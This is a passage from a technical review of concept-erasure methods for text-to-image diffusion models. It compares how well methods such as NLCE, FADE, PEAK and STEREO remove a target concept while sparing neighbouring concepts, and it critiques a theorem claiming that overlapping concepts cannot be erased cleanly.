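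Sun and colleagues motivate the idea with a toy test on the prompt "cat". Halving all the weights hardly changed the picture. Rotating each neuron separately ruined it, while rotating all of them together by a small amount produced a clean picture of something less like a cat. These few sample pictures suggest that a neuron's direction matters more than its length and that the neurons should move together. They don't show that rotation spares neighbours, because the test has no prompt for a dog, and the same rotation would have moved that concept too.

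Rotation is also limited because it preserves the angle between any two outputs. In the opening example, if the neighbour stays at (0.8, 0.6), the target must stay 37 degrees away from it. The furthest the target can go is the mirror position on the neighbour's other side, (0.28, 0.96). That is a long way from (1, 0), but the target still has a component of 0.8 along the neighbour, so the erased concept again stays close to the one the method protects.

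The main test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of ten categories such as cats, dogs, ships and trucks. Averaged over ten separate erasures, CLIP still recognised the erased category in 2.7 percent of pictures. It recognised the other nine in 98.6 percent, the same as before the edit, and in no less than 98.3 percent for any single erasure. None of the nine was lost, because if erasing cats had made dogs disappear entirely, for example, the figure for that erasure would have fallen by about 11 points.

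In a harder test, Sun and colleagues used OCE to erase 100 celebrities at once. A face recogniser then identified the erased celebrities in 3.4 percent of their pictures and 100 other celebrities in 94.4 percent of theirs, compared with 97.5 percent before the edit. With MACE, the figures were 8.0 and 91.6 percent. The 100 others were also OCE's retain set, so the test does not show how the method affects people outside that set. Increasing the weight on erasure by a third lowered OCE's figures to 2.0 and 89.7 percent, so stronger erasure made even protected faces harder to recognise.

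### Putting the neighbours back

NLCE takes a different route. It deletes the target's direction, then returns the deleted content that the neighbours also use. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the edit as

P_c = (I − βP_F) + γP_N P_F

where P_F projects a vector onto the target's directions and P_N projects it onto the neighbours'. The bracket performs the deletion. The last term takes what P_F picked out, keeps the part that lies along the neighbours, and adds it back with weight γ. The method applies P_c to both the key and value matrices.

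With β = γ = 1, the neighbour in the opening example becomes (0.51, 0.98), with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to its original vector. Deletion alone would leave a similarity of 0.6, so returning the shared content helps. The target becomes (0.64, 0.48), as it did under the careful edit, which left the neighbour unchanged. In this small case, re-injection therefore protects the neighbour less well than the careful edit without removing any more of the target.

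NLCE finds the target concept's neighbours automatically. It searches Wikipedia titles for names with similar embeddings, discards those that are abstract or obscure, and ranks the rest by how similar their generated pictures look to the target's. For "Camellia", the list includes gardenia, peony and azalea. For the dog breed "Chow", the search returned Chuño, Chumlee and Shou Zi Chew, and the erasure failed. Searching for "Chow (Dog Breed)" instead returned Pomeranians and corgis.

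Two further stages act only where the target still seems to be forming, whereas the first stage acts everywhere. NLCE adds up the attention maps of the words whose embeddings still have a large component along the target, which gives a map G(x, y) of where the target persists. It then multiplies those words' attention by 1 − G(x, y), and then sets the image features to zero wherever G exceeds a threshold.

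Shi and colleagues erased two flowers (alpine sea holly and camellia) and two dog breeds (Chesapeake Bay retriever and bluetick) from Stable Diffusion v1.4, one at a time. The table shows the average for each pair. "Others" means all the remaining flowers (33) or breeds (93) in the test, not only close neighbours. The original model scored 100 percent throughout. GLoCE is an earlier method that also limits its edit to the region where the target appears.

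| Method | Target flower left (%) | Other flowers (%) | Target breed left (%) | Other breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLCE | 6 | 83.2 | 8 | 77.5 |
| AdaVD | 30 | 70.3 | 0 | 60.7 |
| RECE | 0 | 67.5 | 0 | 67.4 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 8 | 76.7 | 4 | 61.6 |
| GLoCE | 62 | 78.7 | 56 | 74.0 |
| UCE | 16 | 59.9 | 2 | 52.9 |
| MACE | 4 | 56.4 | 0 | 44.1 |

Even with NLCE, almost a quarter of the pictures of other breeds were no longer recognisable as the right breed. Measures of overall picture quality barely reflected such damage. After camellia was erased, for instance, a distance similar to FID rounded to 0.00, although 16 percent of the other flowers were no longer recognisable.

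Oddly, erasing ten breeds at once preserved the rest better than erasing one did, at 91.9 percent. This is probably because, with several targets, NLCE first checks which of them the prompt mentions and applies only those edits. A prompt for a beagle may then run through an unedited model, so the score partly measures how well the method matches prompts to targets. A test of the re-injection weight γ supports this explanation, since changing the weight should have changed the scores if re-injection were responsible for them. Preservation stayed at 91.90 percent for dogs and 91.83 percent for flowers whether γ was 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2.

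For celebrities, γ did make a difference. Every prompt in that test named the target alongside another person, so the edit was always active. The other person remained recognisable in 90 percent of pictures with γ = 0.8, 94 percent with γ = 1.0 and 86 percent with γ = 1.2. Restoring too much of the shared content apparently also does harm.

### Training on the closest relatives

FADE includes the target concept's neighbours in its training. In *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025) find these neighbours by comparing pictures, since names can mislead. For every candidate concept, they generate a set of pictures, convert each into a vector with CLIP's image encoder and average the vectors. The five candidates whose averages have the highest cosine similarity to the target's become its neighbours. For the Welsh springer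 spaniel, the closest were the Brittany spaniel (0.98) and the English springer (0.97).

FADE then trains small add-on matrices in Stable Diffusion v1.4 with three losses. In the formulas below, ε_old is the original model's noise prediction, ε_new is the edited model's, and the averages run over the five neighbours or over examples of the target:

Erasing loss = max(0, average ‖ε_new(target) − ε_old(neighbour)‖² − average ‖ε_new(target) − ε_old(target)‖² + δ)

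Guidance loss = ‖ε_new(target) − ε_old(null)‖²

Adjacency loss = average ‖ε_new(neighbour) − ε_old(neighbour)‖²

The erasing loss reaches zero only when the new prediction for the target is closer to the neighbours' old predictions than to its own old prediction, by a margin δ of 1. If the target is a Welsh springer spaniel, this loss therefore pulls its prediction towards those for other spaniels. The guidance loss pulls it towards the prediction for a neutral concept, "null". The adjacency loss keeps the neighbours' predictions where they were, and its default weight is 1,000, compared with 3 for erasing and 50 for guidance.

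To combine erasure and preservation in one number, Thakral and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the two:

ERB = 2 · A_er · A_adj / (A_er + A_adj + η)

A_er is the percentage of pictures that no longer show the target, A_adj is the average accuracy on the neighbours, and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score is high only when both percentages are high. Receler removed the Welsh springer spaniel from every picture, but accuracy on the neighbours averaged only 2.4 percent, so its score was 4.7.

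The researchers erased three breeds of dog, three flowers and three birds, one at a time, and tested the five closest neighbours of each. The table averages their results. Before erasure, neighbour accuracy averaged about 96 to 98 percent in each group, excluding a bank swallow entry that looks like a misprint. FMN, or Forget-Me-Not, fine-tunes the model to reduce its attention to the target.

| Method | Target removed (%) | Neighbouring dogs (%) | Neighbouring flowers (%) | Neighbouring birds (%) |
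|---|---|---|---|---|
| FADE | 99.9 | 94.3 | 91.5 | 94.1 |
| SPM | 69.7 | 77.0 | 85.9 | 70.7 |
| CA | 62.6 | 71.6 | 70.8 | 64.4 |
| UCE | 99.4 | 46.2 | 51.5 | 36.8 |
| ESD | 100 | 24.7 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| FMN | 92.3 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Receler | 100 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 0.7 |

After either of two baselines, ESD or Receler, erased the blanket flower, prompts for a "Black-eyed Susan flower" could produce a girl with a black eye, and prompts for a "Sweet William flower" could produce a man named William. Besides losing fine distinctions between species, the models had apparently lost so much of the general idea of a flower that they relied on the other words in the name.

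FADE also did the most damage to concepts close to the target. Accuracy fell from 95 to 82 percent on the Brittany spaniel, and from 98 to 84 percent on the Pekinese, the Pomeranian's closest neighbour. It hardly changed on more distant breeds such as the cocker spaniel.

FADE's lead in the table is partly due to the design of the test, which scores the same five neighbours that FADE trained on. Thakral and colleagues did not give the baselines these neighbours. UCE, for example, accepts a list of concepts to preserve, but it received only the general category, such as "dog". In a supplementary test on the 100 nearest classes, 95 of which FADE had not trained on, accuracy stayed above 75 percent. This suggests that the protection extends beyond the training set, though most of those classes are also further from the target, and the test does not include the other methods.

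One experiment removed each of the three losses in turn, with the Welsh springer spaniel as the only target. Without the adjacency loss, neighbour accuracy fell from 93 to 80 percent, as expected, but the target also came back in most pictures, with removal falling from 99.6 to 25.4 percent. This is surprising because a term that protects neighbours would normally make erasure harder. The three losses clearly interact, but one target is too few to explain how.

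FADE's erasure was near-perfect when measured by the classifier, but much less successful when judged by people. Forty participants saw real examples, then judged whether the target was gone and whether its neighbours were still correct. By their scores, FADE succeeded at erasure 52 percent of the time and at preserving neighbours 70 percent of the time, while ESD scored 73 and 37 percent. FADE still had the best balance. Its erasing loss probably explains the gap between the classifier's results and people's judgements, because changing one spaniel breed to another can be enough for a breed classifier to count the target as erased, even though most people would see almost no change.

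Shi and colleagues show a similar shift in NLCE. After they erased alpine sea holly, the pictures still looked much like the original flower, but the classifier labelled them as Mexican aster, clematis or oxeye daisy. This may be acceptable to someone removing a breed or a flower, but a close lookalike would be a poor result for a celebrity's face or a copyrighted character.

### Switching off features instead of directions

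The methods so far treat a concept as a direction, or a small set of directions, in the space of words or predictions. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of recurring features, can divide a concept more finely. If donkeys share only some of the features that make up "horse", an edit could switch off just the features they don't share.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PEAK*, build a method on this idea. They train a sparse autoencoder on activations from one block of the denoising network at all steps, then compare two sets of prompts that match except that only one set contains the target. Each feature f gets a score for each set:

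S_f = (average strength of f over all steps) × (share of steps at which f is among the strongest features)

A feature with an average strength of 2 that is prominent at 80 percent of steps scores 1.6, while one with a strength of 5 that is prominent at only 10 percent scores 0.5. PEAK selects features that score above a high percentile for prompts with the target but not for prompts without it.

Many earlier methods of this kind switched off the selected features during sampling, but PEAK fine-tunes the weights. It trains the edited model to produce weak activations for the selected features and to match the original model on all the others when both are given the same partly denoised picture. The autoencoder only guides training.

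PEAK reduced nudity detections in Stable Diffusion v1.4 from 582 to 6 on prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. STEREO also reached 6, but its FID on ordinary captions was 54.2, compared with PEAK's 41.6, and its CLIP score fell further from the original model's. On three collections of prompts designed to bring nudity back, the average success rate dropped from 96.5 to 5.6 percent. Removing as much nudity with less general damage suggests a more selective edit, but neither FID nor the CLIP score measures the effect on concepts close to nudity.

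PEAK's feature selection may also fail to separate close neighbours. If the target is "horse" and the matched prompts are "a horse in a field" and "a field", a feature for hooves would be strong for the first and weak for the second, so PEAK would select it as specific to horses. Suppressing it could also damage images of donkeys. To spare them, the comparison would need prompts that name donkeys, and even then it could protect only features that the autoencoder had separated.

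### Better separation, weaker erasure or easier neighbours

The scores seem to depend at least as much on how close the tested neighbours are as on the choice of method. UCE preserved 98 percent of the other categories in Sun and colleagues' test on everyday objects, but 53 percent of all other dog breeds in Shi and colleagues' test and 46 percent of the five closest breeds in Thakral and colleagues' test. MACE preserved 97 percent in the first test and 44 percent in the second. The tests also used different classifiers and settings, but a change of classifier is unlikely to explain UCE's 45-point drop between the first two.

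OCE's almost perfect preservation of everyday objects is therefore weak evidence that it spares close neighbours. Six of the seven rival methods in the same test also kept at least 96 percent of the other categories, including CA, which still drew the target about 98 percent of the time.

Thakral and colleagues' results on Imagenette, a set of ten very different objects, have the same weakness. Erasing "tench", a freshwater fish, with FADE lowered average accuracy on the other objects only from 88.2 to 87.9 percent, but none of those objects was another fish. When the researchers tested "tench" against its closest relatives, FADE's balance score was 87, the lowest of its four targets in that test. The classifier recognised "cassette player" in only 25 percent of the original model's pictures of it, so a low score after erasure is weak evidence that the erasure worked.

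Weak erasure explains several other good preservation scores. GLoCE kept 74 percent of other dog breeds on average, but the Chesapeake Bay retriever still appeared in 84 percent of the pictures that should not have contained it. SPM preserved the Pomeranian's neighbours 95 percent of the time, slightly better than FADE, but removed the Pomeranian only 34 percent of the time.

Comparing methods that erased a target equally well avoids this problem. NLCE, AdaVD, RECE, UCE and MACE all removed the bluetick completely, but NLCE kept 76 percent of the other breeds, compared with 73 percent for RECE, 61 for AdaVD, 57 for UCE and 46 for MACE. For alpine sea holly, NLCE and Safe Latent Diffusion both removed the target completely and kept 82 percent of the other flowers. NLCE separates concepts better than most of its rivals, but its lead over the best of them is small.

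FADE's advantage over UCE is much larger. Both methods removed at least 99 percent of targets on average, but FADE kept 93 percent of the closest neighbours and UCE kept 45 percent. Weaker erasure cannot explain that gap, at least as the classifier measured it. Much of the gap might come from FADE having trained on the tested neighbours. A fairer comparison would give UCE the same five neighbours to preserve, then test both methods on close neighbours that neither had been given.

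## A proved limit: overlapping concepts cannot be erased cleanly

FADE and NLCE do less damage to neighbours than older methods, but Wang and colleagues argue that no robust erasure method can avoid damage entirely when concepts overlap. According to their theorem, if other concepts overlap with the target inside the network, any robust erasure must also change the network's response to those concepts, by at least an amount proportional to the overlap. The theorem is meant to cover every method, whereas the two-dimensional projection example showed a conflict between erasing and preserving only for edits that delete a direction.

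### What the theorem measures

The theorem concerns one layer of the denoising network at one step. A prompt p produces a cross-attention activation at every position of the image grid, and averaging over the positions gives a single vector, Φ(p). The vectors from all prompts that lead to a picture of a horse form the horse's activation region. These vectors are separate points, so Wang and colleagues surround each with a ball of radius ρ, which gives the region a volume. The overlap coefficient is a ratio of two volumes:

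κ = (part of the target's region that other concepts' regions also cover) / (the target's whole region)

It is 0 if no other concept enters the horse's region and 1 if other concepts cover all of it.

Two more numbers describe the edited model. An erasure is ε-robust if no prompt at all produces the target with a probability above ε, and this includes prompts that only imply a horse, such as one about a jockey. The edited model achieves γ-preservation if

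average of ‖Φ_new(p) − Φ_old(p)‖ < γ

where the average runs over prompts for all the other concepts and gives each concept equal weight. This makes γ a distance in activation space. It measures how much the network's internal response has changed, and only indirectly how much worse the pictures are.

The theorem connects these quantities:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

The constant L measures how sensitive the pictures are to changes in the activations. If κ is above zero, perfect erasure (ε = 0) and perfect preservation (γ = 0) cannot both occur.

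### The proof, with numbers

The proof begins with two assumptions. The first is that the chance of a horse appearing cannot change faster than the activation does:

|change in the probability of a horse| ≤ L · (distance between the two activations)

This has to hold between any two prompts, and between the original and edited models for the same prompt. The second assumption is that a robust erasure moves every activation in the target's region by at least some distance Δ.

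If a prompt produced a horse every time before the erasure, it does so afterwards with probability at most ε, so that probability has fallen by at least 1 − ε. By the first assumption, the activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. With ε = 0.05 and L = 0.174, this minimum is 0.95/0.174, or about 5.5.

The proof next assumes that at least a fraction κ of the activations from prompts for other concepts lie inside the horse's region. It also assumes that the edit moves these activations by at least 5.5. The rest may not move at all, so the average movement is at least κ · 5.5. This lower bound is 4.4 for a target with κ = 0.81 and 1.5 for one with κ = 0.27.

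The value 0.174 comes from a test on the unedited Stable Diffusion v1.4. Wang and colleagues changed prompts in four ways, from replacing "horse" with "stallion" to replacing it with "castle", and compared the change in activation with the change in the probability that CLIP assigned to the original concept. The limit is the steepest slope among hundreds of pairs, about 0.174, so no pair in the same data could have exceeded it.

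The proof also needs L to hold between the original model and the edited one, which this test did not cover. STEREO's results suggest that L may need to be larger. After STEREO erased "horse", the activations for "castle" and "car" moved by an average of 2.1. With L = 0.174, success on those prompts could fall by at most 37 percentage points. In the picture test, however, success on the control concepts fell to 27 percent of its former level. Those controls were other words, such as "cactus" and "jellyfish", so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. If L is larger, the theorem still holds but guarantees less damage.

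### Estimating κ from 50 prompts

Volumes in a space with so many dimensions are impractical to compute, so Wang and colleagues estimated κ from samples. They put each concept's name into the same 50 prompt templates and recorded the activations in the U-Net's middle block at step 25 of 50. For each target, they considered ten related concepts and three unrelated ones. They then selected neighbours and calculated κ as they did for text embeddings, as the share of the target's activations within a distance ρ of a neighbour's. The radius ρ is the median distance (one minus cosine similarity) between two of the target's activations, and was 0.15 for "horse". The estimates of κ were 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle.

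These numbers are less surprising because some of the neighbours are kinds of the concept itself or other names for it. For "horse", mares alone covered 78 percent of the activations, ponies 72 percent and stallions 66 percent, while donkeys covered 41 percent, zebras 30 percent and mules 22 percent. The five neighbours of "dog" (puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever) are all dogs. For "sunglasses", which scored 0.99, the neighbours included shades and eyeglasses.

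When a neighbour is a type of the target concept, the trade-off follows from the meaning of the words, since a model that can no longer draw any dog cannot draw a labrador. The theorem is more informative about pairs such as horse and donkey, where someone could reasonably want to erase one and keep the other. For those pairs, the measured overlap was about half the headline figure.

Adding neighbours can raise κ but never lower it, so a longer list could inflate the estimate. The effect was small for "horse". Mares alone gave 0.78, adding ponies gave 0.81, and the other five neighbours changed nothing. The estimate for "castle" is less reliable. Each of its six neighbours covered between 5 and 12 percent of its activations, and together they covered 27 percent. Yet Wang and colleagues report that a stricter cutoff left castle with one neighbour and κ still at 0.27, which is impossible if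 no single neighbour covers more than 12 percent. This doubt matters because castle is the only one of the five main targets with a low κ.

### How overlap changes with step and layer

Wang and colleagues repeated the estimate at an earlier and a later step, with the same prompts and random seeds.

| Target | κ at step 10 | κ at step 25 | κ at step 40 | Change from step 10 to step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
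| Dog | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 | −0.09 |
| Bear | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Horse | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 | +0.04 |
| Cat | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.74 | −0.07 |
| Castle | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |

At step 10, castle overlapped with its neighbours almost as much as the animals did with theirs. By step 25, most of that overlap had disappeared. The theory of speciation would predict this if castles, palaces and cathedrals share an early stage and separate before the halfway point. The animals' overlap barely changed, perhaps because a horse and a mare don't have to separate at all. But the evidence for a large early overlap followed by separation comes from only one concept. The radius ρ also depends on how widely the target's activations spread, so a change in that spread could alter κ even if the concepts stayed equally far apart.

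Castle therefore counts as an easy target at step 25 and a hard one at step 10, although the theorem applies to any step at which its assumptions hold. κ also varied across six layers, from 0 to 0.39 for castle and from 0.36 to 0.78 for cat, and in one layer castle scored higher than cat. Wang and colleagues reply that they rely on the ranking of concepts, not on the absolute values. The rankings at the other steps and layers agreed fairly well with the one they used, with rank correlations of at least 0.80.

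### Thirteen methods and ten targets

The main experiment applied thirteen erasure methods to the five targets in Stable Diffusion v1.4. For each target, the researchers generated 100 pictures from prompts that named it, plus another 50 for each related concept and 50 for each control. CLIP then gave every picture one of 65 labels.

Most of the methods appeared in earlier experiments. SEOT is the text-embedding method that Li and colleagues used to remove a man's glasses, and SAeUron switches off sparse-autoencoder features during sampling. Three more are designed specifically to protect concepts other than the target. CPE adds small gates to the cross-attention layers, TRUST fine-tunes only neurons associated with the target, and SAFREE filters the target out of the prompt's embeddings.

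| Method | Target removed (%) | Neighbours kept (%) | Controls kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| EDiff | 79.4 | 73.4 | 95.8 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 |
| SAeUron | 78.4 | 59.0 | 89.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 99.6 | 58.8 | 89.1 |
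| SalUn | 93.7 | 58.4 | 90.2 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| STEREO | 98.5 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

The last two columns compare success rates with those of the original model. SAeUron's averages leave out castle, which its released features do not cover. STEREO's removal rate is the average of its five separate results; the paper's summary table gives 99.8.

On average, no method removed the target from more than 90 percent of pictures while keeping more than 80 percent of its neighbours. TRUST came closest. Other researchers have found similar conflicts. *ActErase* (2026) reports that STEREO removes objects thoroughly but seriously impairs others. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tension between limiting side effects and resisting adversarial prompts.

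The table also shows that much of the damage is avoidable. CPE removed the targets slightly more often than STEREO and kept four times as many neighbours. Each method ran with one configuration, and UCE received no list of concepts to preserve, so the results do not show each method's best performance. FADE, which had the best balance in Thakral and colleagues' test, was not among the thirteen methods.

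For STEREO, damage increased with overlap, as predicted. It kept 31.96 percent of castle's neighbours, 27.60 percent of cat's, 14.71 percent of horse's, 13.75 percent of bear's and 1.81 percent of dog's. To fill the gap between castle and the animals, Wang and colleagues added snake (κ = 0.37), fish (0.52), tree (0.63), butterfly (0.66) and car (0.83), and tested four methods on them. The average share of neighbours that the methods kept fell steadily in that order, but only from 65.0 percent for snake to 58.8 percent for car.

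Across all ten targets, the rank correlation between κ and the share of neighbours kept is −0.81 for STEREO, which is strong for so few targets, and −0.15 for ESD. ESD kept 93.5 percent of the neighbours of "dog", the target with the highest κ, but dogs still appeared in a quarter of the pictures whose prompts named one. STEREO is a fairer test of the theorem than ESD because the theorem applies to robust erasure.

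Only the two targets with the lowest κ had individual results above both thresholds. SEOT removed "castle" from 98 percent of pictures and kept 98 percent of its neighbours, while AdvUnlearn removed it from 100 percent and kept 83 percent. ESD removed "snake" from 97.9 percent of pictures and kept 81.3 percent of its neighbours. Wang and colleagues conclude that κ could identify easily erased targets before anyone edits the model.

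But snake's neighbours were cobras, pythons, boas and other snakes. Most users would not say a model had forgotten snakes if it still drew cobras 81 percent as often as before. The scoring misses this because each picture gets only one label, so a picture of a labrador labelled "labrador" counts as a successful erasure of "dog". By the same reasoning, STEREO's score of 1.81 percent for dog's neighbours could be read as the most thorough erasure in the study. Neighbours that are kinds of the target do not always produce a high κ, as snake and fish show, so this problem cannot explain the whole trend, but it makes the trend poor evidence about neighbours that are not kinds of the target.

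### SDXL and FLUX

Wang and colleagues tested ESD on three targets in SDXL. As predicted, ESD kept a smaller share of neighbours when κ was higher: 90.9 percent for cat (κ = 0.65), 85.0 percent for castle (0.72) and 77.1 percent for dog (0.92). Stronger erasure does not explain this order, because ESD removed cats from 99 percent of pictures and dogs from only 77 percent. But three results would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six.

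Castle's κ was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion v1.4, so a concept that is well separated in one model may not be in another. The estimate also depends heavily on the comparison set, since castle scored 0 in SDXL's denoising network when that set included no other buildings.

For FLUX, a substitute measure based on joint attention failed, giving values near 1 even for an aeroplane and a teapot. ESD kept only 35.6 percent of the neighbours of dog, 37.8 percent for cat and 40.5 percent for castle, while success on unrelated controls stayed above 95 percent. Damage is therefore concentrated on neighbours in FLUX as well as in Stable Diffusion, but these results cannot show whether it increases with κ.

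ESD removed dogs about equally well from all three models, in 75 to 78 percent of pictures, but it kept 93.5 percent of the neighbours in Stable Diffusion v1.4, 77.1 percent in SDXL and 35.6 percent in FLUX. The architecture may not be responsible for this difference, because the researchers used different training settings for each model and, in FLUX, trained attention weights in all 57 blocks.

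### Is the damage proportional to the overlap?

The theorem's prediction is about activations, so Wang and colleagues also measured how far each fine-tuning method moved them for 200 neighbour prompts per target. If STEREO did only the minimum damage, the movement would equal κ(1 − ε)/L, and κ divided by the movement would be the same for every target.

They measured the movement in a layer from the upsampling half of the U-Net but took κ from the middle block. The table below gives the ratio with the middle-block κ and with the κ they report for the layer where they measured the movement.

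| Target | Movement with STEREO | κ, middle block | Ratio × 1,000 | κ, same layer | Ratio × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 75.9 | 0.27 | 3.6 | 0.39 | 5.1 |
| Cat | 234.2 | 0.77 | 3.3 | 0.36 | 1.5 |
| Horse | 233.4 | 0.81 | 3.5 | 0.61 | 2.6 |
| Bear | 240.9 | 0.82 | 3.4 | 0.91 | 3.8 |
| Dog | 257.0 | 0.89 | 3.5 | 0.76 | 3.0 |

The ratio is nearly constant when κ comes from the middle block. Wang and colleagues multiply the ratio by 1 − ε to get an L between 0.0032 and 0.0035, and conclude that STEREO operates at the limit. The constant ratio supports a proportional relationship, but it does not test the value of L, because L comes from the same data. The earlier value of 0.174 cannot serve as a check either, because it came from a different layer and from activations averaged over the picture. The movements here use every position separately, which is enough to make them much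 larger.

The five matches are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the four animals have similar values of κ and similar movements. The result therefore depends largely on castle, where both are about a third as large. With κ from the same layer, the ratio for castle is more than three times the ratio for cat. Wang and colleagues point out that the two layers rank the targets similarly, but similar rankings don't show that the values are proportional.

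AdvUnlearn's results are another reason to doubt that STEREO is at the limit. AdvUnlearn removed the cat from every picture, even when the prompt only implied one, and moved the neighbours' activations by 110.5. STEREO moved them by 234.2 and removed fewer cats. Unless L differs greatly between the two edited models, STEREO did at least twice the necessary damage.

The experiments also use an average where the theorem uses a worst case. In the theorem, ε is the highest probability that any prompt produces the target. For STEREO, Wang and colleagues used 0.035, the average rate at which indirect prompts still produced it. If even one prompt reliably brings the target back, ε is 1 and the theorem does not guarantee any damage.

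### Why overlap alone does not force damage

κ is a share of the target's region, but the proof needs a share of the prompts for other concepts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this as an extra condition in the appendix. They say that it holds if activations are spread roughly evenly through each concept's region, but that is not enough.

The paper's list of 65 labels shows why. It contains "horse" and 64 other concepts, seven of which are neighbours of horse. The paper describes overlap with the other 57 as negligible. Even if every prompt for the seven neighbours fell inside the horse's region, that would be only 11 percent of the prompts for the 64 concepts, whereas κ is 81 percent. The guaranteed average change would be about a seventh of what the theorem states, and it would shrink further as the list of unrelated concepts grew. Averaging over neighbours alone, as the experiments do,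 makes the condition more plausible. But κ measures how much of the horse's region donkeys cover, which could differ from the share of donkeys inside that region.

The second assumption is a more serious problem. The calculation that forces an activation to move applies only to prompts that used to produce a horse. A donkey prompt did not, so its probability of producing a horse does not have to fall, and the first assumption does not require its activation to move. The proof extends the result to donkeys by assuming "continuity of the displacement field", the idea that an edit moves nearby activations by similar amounts. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, that an edit that moves horse activations must also move the donkey activations near them.

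In the continuity condition, "nearby" also has to cover a distance greater than the movement needed to erase the horse. By the first assumption, a prompt that always produces a horse and one that never does must be at least 1/L apart, while erasing the horse requires a movement of only (1 − ε)/L.

An edit can break this condition by using information from outside the measured layer. Suppose prompts for a horse and a donkey produce almost the same averaged activation there. The original model still draws two different animals, so it must distinguish the prompts elsewhere, such as in other layers or in the text embeddings that every cross-attention layer receives. An erasure method could use the same information to change the model's response to "horse" without affecting its response to "donkey".

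Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, show mathematically how this could work. They introduced CPE, and began with a limit on simpler edits. Suppose that an edit adds ΔW to the key or value weights, and that the word vectors of other concepts vary around a mean μ with variance σ² in every direction. The average squared change to their keys or values is then

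σ²‖ΔW‖² + ‖ΔWμ‖²

The first term grows with the size of the edit, whatever its direction. Multiplying the edit by a gate that equals 1 for embeddings of the target and 0 for everything else makes the change to other concepts exactly zero.

Lee and colleagues call such a perfect gate infeasible. It would have to recognise every prompt that could produce the target, and distinguish "Bill Clinton" from "Bill Murray" even though the names share a word. CPE learns an approximate gate. GLoCE uses one that responds to activations in the image, and *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Lim and Chun, 2025) likewise describes the ideal version as unobtainable. Both claims concern practical difficulty. A theorem covering every mechanism would also have to rule out the perfect gate, and this one does so only under the assumption that nearby activations move together.

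Wang and colleagues partly answer this. They limit the theorem to methods that move the target's activations as the second assumption requires, and they describe L as a network-wide constant that also covers changes elsewhere, including those passing through the skip connections. They also tested CPE, which still lost more than a quarter of the neighbours despite its gate.

The restriction excludes existing methods as well as hypothetical ones. SEOT removed castles from 98 percent of pictures without measurably moving the activations in the layer that Wang and colleagues measured. SAeUron moved those activations about ten times as far as the fine-tuning methods did, yet it kept 82 percent of the neighbours of "horse". Movement in one layer is therefore an unreliable measure of both erasure and damage to neighbouring concepts.

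### Changing the overlap itself

Comparing castles with dogs cannot isolate the effect of overlap, because they differ in many other ways. A cleaner experiment would keep the concepts and erasure method the same and change only how much the concepts overlap. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) ran an experiment close to this on language models in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. Earlier work, such as *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), had found that unlearning is harder when the data to forget and the data to keep are more entangled, but it compared different sets of data within the same model.

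Wybitul and colleagues trained six small language models on English Wikipedia and tried to make them forget biology. They let biology articles change only a small set of weights in each layer, and varied the share of training that used this restriction from none to all. By three measures, biology was better separated from other subjects when more of the training used the restriction.

They then applied three unlearning methods to every model and compared the damage to other knowledge at the same level of forgetting. With two of the methods, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much as the most entangled one. With the third, the loss was 1.3 times smaller, and the error ranges overlapped. Because the data and unlearning methods stayed the same, this is much better evidence that overlap causes damage than a correlation across ten concepts. Wybitul and colleagues caution that the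 restriction may also have changed other properties of the models.

The closest equivalent to neighbour concepts was a group of articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science, which the unlearning methods did not try to protect. Unlearning damaged these subjects more than distant ones. With two of the three methods, the damage to them was smaller in the models that kept biology more separate, while the results for the third were unclear.

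## The case of violence, and why a decision boundary does not show where to cut

In the introduction to *GrOCE*, Han and colleagues give an example of entanglement in which changing "violence" can also alter "conflict", "action" or even "intensity". The introduction includes no measurement of this effect, but the example is plausible. A brawl, a boxing match and a rugby tackle involve similar poses and movements, and in causal tracing, one cross-attention layer in the middle block could restore only actions.

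The rest of the paper doesn't test it either. In the supplement, Han and colleagues erased violence, shooting and pornography together. The CLIP score for violence fell from 29.2 to 19.3, almost exactly MACE's score. The only other concept they checked was Hello Kitty. GrOCE's FID for Hello Kitty was 0, as expected from a filter that passes unflagged prompts to an unchanged model, while MACE's was 89.7. Hello Kitty has so little in common with violence that MACE's figure suggests general damage, but it doesn't show whether "conflict" or "action" was damaged more.

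The supplement also uses the prompt "Two men are fighting", with "violence" as the target, to show GrOCE suppressing the target's whole cluster. A fight is a clear case of conflict, so the change described as unintended in the introduction is the method's purpose in the supplement.

To test their claim, researchers would first have to decide which neighbouring concepts erasure should leave intact, such as boxing matches, peaceful protests and police officers directing traffic, and then count how often an edited model still draws them. Wang and colleagues' lower bound cannot replace such a test, because their main experiments estimated the overlap for animals and objects.

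### Bloodshed, gunfights and riots

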